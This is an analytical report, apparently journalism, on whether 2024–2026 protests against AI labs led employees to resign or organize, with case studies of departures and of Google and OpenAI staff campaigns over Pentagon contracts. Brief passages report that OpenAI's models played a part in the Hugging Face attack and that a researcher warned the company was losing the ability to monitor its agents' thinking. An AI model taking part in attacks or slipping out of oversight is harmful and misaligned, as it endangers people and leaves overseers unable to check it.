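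The sceptic suggested that the strike might matter even to people who already agreed, because they might start talking about it with colleagues. This is plausible, since asking a colleague what she thinks of the man outside is much easier than telling her, unprompted, that your joint project may kill everyone. The researcher who came out to question Trazzi and Sheremet had something new to discuss with colleagues when he went back in, whatever he thought of their answers.

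Such a conversation could also go badly for the protesters. If colleagues laugh at the hunger striker, a worried employee learns that her opinion is unpopular and may become quieter. A protest can just as easily reveal hidden contempt as the hidden agreement that Trazzi's supporters assume exists. The outcome depends on what the staff already think and how the protesters behave.

As evidence that staff discussed the protest, Trazzi cites comments that friends at DeepMind sent him about his documentary, but he does not describe what they said to one another. To answer the sceptic, somebody inside DeepMind would have to report that the strike came up over lunch or in a meeting and describe what people did as a result.

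### Reasons for keeping quiet

Employees may have avoided protesters partly out of fear. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after receiving information about a possible threat. According to an internal Slack message reported by WIRED, someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees." The company told staff to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team said there was no indication of an active threat.

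Stop AI identified the man as its co-founder Sam Kirchner. It said in a public statement that he had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group said it had expelled him and warned the police and the companies. It also said it knew of no specific threat and was worried that he might harm himself. Kirchner had already written online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader thought that ending was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people were worried about being attacked.

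PauseAI US responded that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and that it turns away signs with words or images that people could take as a threat, including pictures of blood. The group had good reason to distinguish itself from Stop AI, but an employee walking into work might not know which group was outside. In April 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, though he had been active on PauseAI's Discord server (Fortune, 2026).

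These events cannot explain why DeepMind researchers looked at the floor in September 2025, because both happened later. The lockdown may partly explain what Platformer saw at OpenAI in March 2026, less than four months after it. The precautions also made reactions harder to study, because protesters and journalists cannot tell who works at a lab if employees take off their badges and leave their company hoodies at home.

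Company rules may keep others silent. Employers commonly restrict what staff can tell the press, and an employee may not be sure whether an opinion about a protest counts as company business. Such rules cannot fully explain the silence, since Hubinger said publicly that the technology might kill everyone. But he led a research team and was known outside the company, so he may have had more freedom to speak than a junior engineer. Some employees would also risk their visas as well as their income. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her.

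Some people were cautious even about a request that management supported. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest employers, both officially endorsed the Pacing the Frontier petition in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Yet 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by July 28, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Given that caution, it is unsurprising that nobody would publicly support people who were blocking the door.

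### Surveys

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of frontier lab employees about the protests or about whether they would support a pause. The available surveys cover other groups or other questions.

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, surveyed experts on AGI safety and governance for its 2023 *New Survey*. Of the 92 experts it contacted, 51 replied, from AGI labs, universities and civil society. They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. The results show which safety practices these specialists favored, but GovAI did not ask what they thought of protesters. The respondents who worked at labs also probably knew and cared more about safety than the average engineer there. Because 41 experts did not reply, even a statement that every respondent supported would have had confirmed support from only 55 percent of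 those contacted.

In 2022, the research project AI Impacts surveyed a broader group, people who publish machine learning research. The typical respondent put the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, as Fortune reported. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability cannot be higher than the total, which suggests that these estimates depend heavily on wording. Most of the respondents probably did not work at a frontier lab, and we cannot infer from a researcher's estimate of the danger whether she wants her employer to stop.

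Signatures on the Pacing the Frontier petition give a very rough idea of how opinion differs between companies. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's, including DeepMind (reproduced in thezvi, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The gap fits Trazzi's belief that Anthropic's employees care more about safety. But thezvi thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, so many employees who did not sign may never have received an invitation. The Next Web also noted that the petition did not ask anyone to slow down or pause at the time, so signing it did not imply support for the marchers' demands.

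An online proposal for a collective walkout includes a more relevant survey. It suggests first asking lab researchers under what conditions they would step away from work that makes AI more capable. If enough were willing, they could then pledge to do so for some months once enough of their peers at all the major labs had made the same pledge. A public website would show the number of pledges at each company without naming the company. This would measure willingness to act, which friendly conversations and estimates of extinction risk do not. The proposal's author admits to having no entirely safe way to check that respondents work at a lab, since verifying their work email addresses could expose them.

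## Whether anyone left because of the protests

Nobody who has publicly explained leaving a frontier lab seems to have cited a protest as a reason. Several people left within days or weeks of a demonstration, but they cited internal matters, such as a safety dispute or a Pentagon contract. A protest could still have influenced some of them, or some of the many people who leave without explaining why.

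### Four tests

To credit a resignation to a protest with confidence, an observer would want four things to be true:

1. The employee decided to leave after the protest.
2. She had contact with the campaign, for instance by talking to a protester or reading a leaflet.
3. She named the protest as a reason.
4. Her other reasons would not have been enough without it.

Timing is the easiest test to pass and the least informative. Protesters have appeared outside OpenAI since February 2024, so everyone who has decided to leave the company since then passes it. The test can also mislead, because people often announce a resignation weeks or months after deciding to leave. Contact is harder to establish. Employees who worked in a building with a protest outside could have met the protesters, but many walked past without stopping.

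A person's own statement is the best evidence available, though people can misjudge or conceal their motives. The fourth test is the strictest, and someone who fails it may still have been influenced. For example, an engineer who had already written her resignation letter might send it a week early because of a sign outside the office, but she would have left anyway.

The table shows how the tests apply to ten people who left frontier labs and publicly raised concerns about safety or ethics. The third column lists the latest known protest at the company before each departure or announcement.

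| Person and company | Left or announced | Earlier protest there | Contact with campaign | Named a protest | Other reason that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI | Feb 2024 | Feb 2024 rally (same month) | None reported | No | Lost faith in how OpenAI would handle AGI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Feb 2024 rally | None reported before he left | No | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
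| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | May 2024 rally | None reported | No | Long dispute over the company's priorities |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Left Nov 2024, announced Jan 2025 | Oct 2024 blockade | None reported | No | Probably fear of the race to AGI |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Sept 2025 hunger strike | None reported | No | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Feb 2026 | Feb 2025 blockade | None reported | No | Advertising in ChatGPT |
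| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | March 2026 | March 2026 QuitGPT protest | None reported | No | Pentagon contract |
| Alexander Turner, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Feb 2026 London march | None reported | No | Google's military contract |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Sept 2026 | July 2026 march | None reported before he left | No | Race towards superintelligence |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Oct 2026 | Sept 2026 march | None reported | No | Careless safety culture |

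The "No" entries are provisional. Most of these people explained themselves in long posts, letters or essays. Journalists quoted these only in part and might well have cut a passing remark about a rally.

### The departures of 2024

Leike's departure is one of the closest in time to a protest. On May 13, 2024, the day of the international protests that TIME covered, someone outside OpenAI held up the sign telling its employees to quit. Leike announced his resignation two days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time before they reached a breaking point. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) also attributes his departure to those disagreements. The dispute began before the protest and was serious enough to explain his resignation. He then went to Anthropic to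 continue his safety research, so he did not stop working for frontier labs.

Saunders resigned in February 2024, the month protesters first pleaded with OpenAI's engineers as they went home. He was one of four witnesses at a Senate hearing that September (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). He said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Kokotajlo left in April and gave almost the same reason. KTVU reports that he gave up a high salary.

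Both men's reasons resemble the February protest organizers' argument that nobody could trust OpenAI to keep to its own limits. Even without the protest, though, employees had reason to wonder who controlled the company, because the board had fired Sam Altman only three months earlier and he had returned within days.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. The concentration of losses on one team suggests a cause within the company, because engineers on other teams passed the same protesters on their way home and there is no report that half of them left. Safety researchers were the most likely to listen to the protesters, but they also had the most direct experience of the dispute that Leike described.

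Adler's case shows why announcement dates are unreliable for matching departures to protests. Fortune (2025) reported that he publicly called the race to AGI a risky gamble in January 2025, but he had left the previous November, within weeks of Stop AI's announced blockade.

### Early 2026: a vague letter, advertising and the Pentagon

Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced his departure on February 9, 2026. In a letter he posted that day, reproduced in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he warned that "the world is in peril" and said that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

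Sharma's letter is vague enough to fit almost any explanation for his departure. Guido Reichstadter had ended his hunger strike outside Anthropic about four months earlier, but it is unclear how much Sharma thought about it, if at all. Sharma's plan to become "invisible" and study poetry, reported by Tech Brew (2026), was unusual for someone alarmed about the world.

Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, explained her resignation much more clearly in a New York Times essay that week, saying she had left over the company's decision to show ads in ChatGPT. Tech Brew reports that she compared OpenAI to Facebook and described what users had told the chatbot as an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises to label the ads and prevent them from influencing answers. Advertising was not among the reported demands of the protests outside OpenAI, so it is hard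 to see how the protests could have given her this reason.

Based on timing and subject together, the strongest candidate for a departure caused by the protests is Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work. She resigned on March 7, 2026, four days after QuitGPT supporters chanted "Quit your job!" outside the headquarters, as Platformer reported. She objected to the Pentagon contract they were protesting. In her public statement, she said OpenAI should have deliberated more over surveillance of Americans without court oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorization.

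But the contract both drew the protesters and gave the executive a reason to leave, so she could have resigned a few days after the protest without ever knowing about it. In an open letter, many of her colleagues had also objected to Pentagon surveillance, and she is more likely to have discussed the contract with them than with the protesters. Turner also left over a military contract, in that case Google DeepMind's, after arguing against it inside the company for months.

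### Jacob Coxon's two decisions

Coxon had more opportunities than most to see a protest. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after four months, so he must have joined around May and been there when Stop the AI Race marched there in July. If he came directly from OpenAI, he was working there when protesters chalked "Quit your job" outside it in March. He would then have left OpenAI within a few months of that protest, but to join another frontier lab.

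Coxon, by his own account, at first meant only to leave. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He concluded only later that the resignation itself could be useful, and decided to make it public. A protest might affect either decision, by persuading a researcher that her work is wrong or by showing someone who has already decided to leave that the public is ready to listen. Coxon does not mention protesters in connection with either decision.

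Coxon described fears that he had picked up at work. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time", and he pointed to the Hugging Face attack that July as a warning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. Stop the AI Race makes a similar argument, but a pretraining researcher could reach that conclusion from what he heard in the office.

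His choice may also have been easier financially than the first headlines suggested. Axios had reported that he gave up his Anthropic shares. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, and these could be worth a lot if that company goes public. At Stanford in November he called the stake "blood money" and said he was keeping it because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organizations. An employee with no shares from a previous employer would have risked more by following his example.

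### Robinson, and a count that includes the wrong people

David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, sixteen days after protesters urged the company's staff to quit. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. In three and a half years there, he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches and concluded that the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule, as summarized in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

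Infobae reports that Robinson later told Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcast host, that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it continued to train and release them. A company spokesman had answered his essay by saying that OpenAI pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint covers years of launches, so a single march in September is unlikely to have caused it, though the march could have influenced when he spoke.

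Infobae counts at least 14 senior people who left OpenAI in 2026. They include operations and product managers, so the total is not a count of dissenters. Even the departures of Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, who led work on AI ethics, do not by themselves indicate a protest. People in such jobs also leave because they are tired or have a better offer.

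OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, citing a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The firings are not evidence that protesters persuaded anyone to resign, although a tally of safety researchers who left OpenAI that autumn might include them as three departures soon after a march.

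### From the lab to the protest

Former employees have joined the campaigns after leaving. On October 5, 2026, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testified to the New York City Council about the dangers of AI, while people protested against AI and data centers in the park outside. Ya Libnan's *‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that Turner warned that the United States might be building its own adversary, and that Kokotajlo called for the industry to slow down and be more open. In the parts of their testimony that reporters quoted, the former employees criticized the companies and did not mention protesters. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the council was considering a law to give whistleblowers a share of any fines, which might encourage employees who worry about money to speak up more than a protest outside the office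 would.

Six weeks later, the former researchers Coxon and Kokotajlo spoke at the rally outside Anthropic. Coxon had resigned ten weeks before the rally, and Kokotajlo more than two and a half years before. Both left their jobs before joining the protest, so their speeches are not evidence that the movement led them to quit.

Coxon had become convinced that technical work would not be enough in the time available. "The only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action," he told Agence France-Presse that day. It is natural for people who leave a lab out of fear to turn to protest, because they have given up their influence inside, no longer risk their jobs by appearing in public, and have journalists who want to hear from them. Campaigners can therefore benefit from resignations they did not cause.

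Coxon may even have influenced the protesters, rather than the reverse. On September 17, nine days after he resigned, Stop the AI Race's marchers made their first reported appeal for employees to quit. His resignation was already famous by then, and the attention it got might have given someone in the crowd the idea.

His own request to researchers was milder and did not require them to resign. In the thread announcing his resignation, he asked whether they should put their heads down "or take this moment to call for different conditions", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). David Krueger had doubts about reaching Anthropic's remaining staff because he believed some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

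### Why staff totals cannot settle the matter

If leavers do not mention protests, an investigator might instead check whether more people resign after one. Take a lab with 4,500 staff, and assume that 10 percent leave each year for all reasons. The average number of departures per month is

4,500 × 0.10 ÷ 12 = 37.5.

The actual number will vary by chance. If people decide independently whether to leave, it follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. Here that is √37.5, or about 6, so in most months between 31 and 44 people would leave even if there were no protest.

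Suppose a protest persuades five extra people to leave within a month. That would be a large effect for a few dozen protesters, and it would raise the expected number of departures from 37.5 to 42.5. But even without a protest, 43 or more people would leave in about one month in five. An investigator might avoid false alarms by looking only at months with at least 50 departures, but she would then miss the protest's effect about six times out of seven.

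A longer record would help if the effect lasted. Five extra departures every month for a year would raise the total from 450 to 510, and chance variation over a year is only about 21. But nobody knows what the total would have been without the protests. The extra 60 departures would raise annual turnover from 10 percent of staff to 11.3 percent, and a rival's recruitment drive or a date on which many shares vest could easily do the same. Employees also follow friends and managers who leave, which makes monthly numbers more erratic than the Poisson calculation assumes.

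Comparing offices with and without protests would avoid some of these problems, but protesters do not choose offices at random. They go where a company has just done something they object to, as at OpenAI in March 2026, and its staff may be leaving for the same reason.

Looking at a small team makes it easier to rule out chance, but it doesn't show why people left. A team of 30 with the same turnover would lose three people in a year, so five departures in one month would clearly stand out. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024. The losses were obvious, but people still had to read the departing researchers' statements to learn their reasons.

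### People who never appear on a list of resignations

A candidate who turns down a job because of a protest deprives the lab of her skills, just as an employee who resigns does. But she has no colleagues there to notice her absence and no departure to announce. Nicholas Carlini published his reasons for choosing Anthropic and might have done the same had he declined, but most candidates explain their choice only to a recruiter, if at all.

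A lab could count how many candidates refuse its offers, but the count would be as noisy as the one for resignations. If it made 200 offers in a year and 70 percent of candidates normally accepted, refusals would vary by about 6 from chance alone, so five refusals inspired by a protest would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. To identify them, the lab would have to ask each candidate why she declined, and she would have to answer honestly.

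Employees who refuse an assignment are even harder to find than those who quit. A manager can give the task to someone else, and both manager and employee may prefer that nobody hears about it. Employees who intend to stay have good reason to cite workload or interest rather than conscience. Those at OpenAI had more reason to be discreet after the company's firings in October 2026.

Criticism could also change a company without anyone leaving. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. If he is right, a company might make a concession early to prevent resignations, and an effective campaign would then produce fewer departures than an ineffective one. But Wiblin is describing the combined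 pressure from employees, journalists, experts and advocates, so it is hard to tell from his argument how much a rally contributes.

### No documented case, and no effect

The lack of a documented case is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten people who left because of a protest would say so in public. If three people had left for that reason, the chance that none of them would have said so is

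0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%.

If 30 had left, the chance of silence would be only 4 percent. On this assumption, dozens of such resignations are unlikely, but two or three would be quite compatible with the silence.

Perhaps fewer than one in ten employees who quit because of protests would say so publicly. A researcher who leaves to warn the public wants people to believe her because of what she saw inside the company, and she might weaken that authority by saying that a protester changed her mind. She also may not know that a protest influenced her, if it was one she never saw but that led a colleague to raise the subject at lunch. If only one in a hundred would publicly credit the protests, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of 30 such people would do so.

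The protesters, on the other hand, have strong reason to publicize a success. *Do you work at an AI lab* offered practical help to anyone who resigned, so a reader who quit because of it would have known whom to tell. Michaël Trazzi publicized even kind words from DeepMind employees. A researcher who quit after talking to him would have been much better publicity for the hunger strike, even if she had asked to remain anonymous.

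## Whether outside pressure helps or hinders organizing from inside

A protest that persuades nobody to leave may still affect the employees who stay and organize. An engineer who objects to a contract may get a better hearing when customers are cancelling subscriptions over it, or a worse one if her colleagues associate her objection with protesters who chain doors shut. Between November 2025 and July 2026, outside campaigns and employees' own efforts overlapped closely enough that it is possible to look for signs of either effect.

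### The Pentagon's ultimatum and OpenAI's contract

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift two bans in their existing contract, on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and on using it for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it did not agree by February 27. Platformer notes that this label had previously been used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out its threat the following week. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on the day of the deadline and said it contained the same two protections.

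By then, employees of OpenAI and Google were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies to hold to Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their argument that the Pentagon was making each company fear the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." This resembles Granovetter's explanation of why people who agree may still do nothing. Engadget counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The organizers said they had no affiliation with any AI company, so outsiders ran the best-known employee letter of the dispute.

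A few OpenAI employees also criticized the contract under their own names, if WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* is accurate. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, called the added restrictions "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he didn't think the deal was worth it, and nearly 500,000 people saw the post.

The street protests came last. Unidentified people chalked messages outside OpenAI on February 28, and QuitGPT supporters, whose boycott had begun several weeks earlier, rallied there on March 3. That week, Platformer reported that OpenAI was negotiating with the Pentagon again to add more safeguards, after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public.

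The only direct claim about OpenAI's motives came from a rival, Dario Amodei. In a leaked message to his staff, he described the safeguards in OpenAI's contract as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He wrote that OpenAI had accepted them mainly because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses."

Amodei apologized for the message on March 5 and said he had written it six days earlier. That was February 27, before the chalk and the rally, so he cannot have been describing a response to either. He may have had the staff letter in mind. But he was an angry competitor guessing at another company's reasons, and his apology said the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views". If he was right anyway, OpenAI's employees had enough power to make managers want to satisfy them, but they could not get limits that Amodei thought were real.

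His message cannot explain why OpenAI later reopened the negotiations. By that time the company faced the staff letter, a boycott said to have millions of supporters, hostile news coverage and a rally of a few dozen people. The rally was the smallest of these, and OpenAI's managers already knew that people were angry. The boycott and the coverage are more likely to have influenced the company from outside, since Platformer reports that OpenAI was trying to reassure the public. Without an account from someone at OpenAI, nobody can say how much the employees contributed.

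### Alexander Turner's campaign at Google

The most detailed account of inside organizing during the dispute comes from Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He describes his own efforts and concedes that readers cannot check what he says about private conversations. But he also records his failures, which makes his account more useful than one that reports only successes.

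Turner started with a different grievance. In January 2026, officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wanted Google to stop, but it had already ignored a large petition. He assumed that its executives had prepared for activists' standard tactics, and judged that sit-ins and strikes would not work.

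He also doubted that mass resignation, which protesters outside the labs had recommended, would work. He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought perhaps ten resignations from that group would be enough, or that one might be if Jeff Dean was ready to leave. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project, had publicly criticized immigration enforcement.

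Turner wrote to Dean on February 9. Dean suggested that he email Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, along with Demis Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch a few weeks later.

Before they met, the Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic, and Turner began trying to stop Google from accepting the terms that Anthropic was resisting. On February 26 he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel calling on the industry to stand with Anthropic, and it received more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organizing through its large internal channels, so he privately asked those who had reacted to sign a petition addressed to Dean. About 250 people from DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two.

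This resembles the chain reaction that a protest is supposed to start. Clicking on a heart carried almost no risk and showed colleagues that others agreed, and many people then did something slightly riskier. But the sequence started with a colleague's message about a news story rather than with a protest.

### A coalition of one

Turner did not want many people to threaten to resign together, because he thought a company could break up such a group by offering some of its senior members $15 million each to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that anyone was leaving and would stay too. In Granovetter's terms, buying out the people with the lowest thresholds can keep those with higher thresholds from acting. Turner found several senior colleagues who signaled that they would support Dean, but he intended the threat to depend on Dean alone.

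In 2018 Dean signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as did Hassabis and DeepMind. Turner concluded from this that Dean had in effect already agreed to quit if Google sold unrestricted AI to the Pentagon.

He also expected Pichai to meet any threat with vague promises, so he used vacation days to draft 25 pages of contract language that Dean could demand. The draft required human control over each use of force, while still allowing missile defense, and barred the use of AI to turn bulk data into files on people who were not under investigation. A seven-member board under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to give its AI staff a yearly report of any cases in which managers overruled the board. An expert on military law told him the draft was "actually pretty good".

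At lunch on March 17, Turner proposed that Dean lead the board, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private. On April 1, Turner sent the draft to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. When he pressed the two senior staff again, they did not reply.

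In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. Google signed one anyway, allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the Pentagon should not use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner, who learned of the deal from a Signal group chat, considers these limits unenforceable because the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

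He then resigned. He had been thinking about leaving since February and believes he would have stayed a few more months if Google had refused. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his account. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system.

In Turner's figures, support shrinks quickly as the personal risk rises. More than 600 people signed the letter to Pichai, about 250 signed the private petition to Dean, and 18 from DeepMind signed a public court filing in support of Anthropic. Two are known to have left. The lists had different organizers and reached different people, and Turner attributes the small number of signatures on the court filing to haste. Even so, campaigners who urge engineers to resign are asking for something almost nobody did.

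### Did the staff campaign change anything?

Turner points to the court filing as one effect. It was an amicus brief, in which outsiders to a lawsuit give a judge their views. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, organized it so that AI professionals could support Anthropic's legal challenge to its designation as a supply chain risk. Turner recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind. He also asked Dean, who signed.

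On March 18, in an article Turner quotes, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks said this was because Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. A former official added that the signatures on the brief had increased the concern. The sources were anonymous, but they were describing the Pentagon's worries, not claiming credit for a campaign. This is the best evidence in the dispute that employees affected a decision-maker, and their leverage came partly from a protest other employees had held eight years earlier.

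It only delayed the Pentagon. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign, which means nobody tested Turner's theory about irreplaceable people. His low opinion of mass resignation also has a clear counterexample. In November 2023, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They made up 96 percent of the staff and had somewhere to go. A hundred engineers would have been a tiny fraction of Google's workforce, so a protest that persuaded that many people to quit would be a major success for its organizers but might have little effect on Google.

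### The outside help Turner wanted

Turner complains that outsiders applied too little pressure. When he heard of the ultimatum, he was at a Paris conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, for a public statement, and Bengio's office declined. He then asked Stuart Russell, whose laboratory he had worked in and who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

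Russell agreed to try. From the stage that day he called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said that the association would probably poll its members on whether to take a position. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote. The poll never took place, and neither Russell nor the association issued a statement. For two months Turner asked the association's interim director for help, including private introductions to decision-makers at Google, and got none. Turner, who is the source for all of this, says the director gave him several reasons for the silence, one of which was that Anthropic had already stood firm.

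QuitGPT and the street protests play no part in his story. He wanted help from scientists whom Google's leaders respected, and a private phone call from Russell might have helped him more than a protest outside the office. But he did not oppose public pressure. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark of June 2026 that only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies, and asks where that pressure had been.

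### Google and OpenAI compared

Judging by signatures, Google's employees organized on a larger scale than OpenAI's. They supplied most of the early names on the joint letter and then ran two campaigns of their own. But Turner thinks Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI did.

One difference is that the boycott targeted OpenAI. QuitGPT recommended Gemini as a replacement for ChatGPT, and a woman at the March rally told Platformer that the week's events had pushed her to make that switch. A campaign against Pentagon deals was sending Google customers while Turner was trying to convince the company that such a deal would hurt it. Hundreds of people had marched past DeepMind's London office in late February, but they were protesting against AI in general.

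This comparison suggests that employees get further when their company is also losing business, but it covers only two companies, and they differed in other ways. OpenAI signed while the whole industry was watching the deadline, whereas Google signed two months later. OpenAI also depends on ChatGPT, while Google has many other sources of income. Finally, Google faced antitrust cases from the government it was negotiating with, and Turner had cited them in a memo predicting that Google would give in.

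Companies can also do what campaigners want without their pressure. On February 11, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources. The withdrawal came two weeks before the ultimatum and the staff letters, but Bloomberg did not reveal it until much later. If Google had withdrawn a month later, both the petitioners and the protesters could easily have claimed credit.

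### The July march and the employees' petition

Seventeen days after Stop the AI Race's march of July 11, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, an argument the marchers would recognize. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause.

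The timing means very little, because there were so many protests in 2026. Take the eleven listed for that year in the table of protests above, and count the London march as February 28. Of the 265 days from then until November 19, 121 were either the day of a protest or one of the next 17 days:

121 ÷ 265 ≈ 46%.

A petition published on a random day in that period would have had an almost even chance of coming as soon after a protest as this one did.

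It is not publicly known when the organizers began collecting signatures. The petition had more than 1,000 on the day it appeared, so they must have been collecting them privately. If they started before July 11, the march did not prompt them. They could also have started afterwards, since Turner gathered 250 names in a day or two and February's joint letter quickly approached a thousand.

Press accounts differ on whether nonprofit groups organized the petition or only supported it, but it had a central team of some kind. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name but that the petition's organizers thought his pseudonym was "cooler", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The petition was therefore partly a statement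 of company policy, and signing it carried less risk than signing Turner's petition, which opposed a deal his managers were considering.

### What the signatories gave as their reasons

By the time 1,171 people had signed, 76 had added personal comments. The Pacing the Frontier website displays a dozen of these most prominently, some of them shortened, and none mentions a protest. Most of the writers were worried about the speed of AI progress. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, wrote that the recent pace had still been "a shock". Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real weaknesses in software. Gao compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems create ever better ones, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

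Reporters explained the petition in similar terms. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) linked it to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its models had played a part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios traced the change of mood to April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. On June 4, five weeks before the march, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. When the company endorsed the petition, it cited its own research from June.

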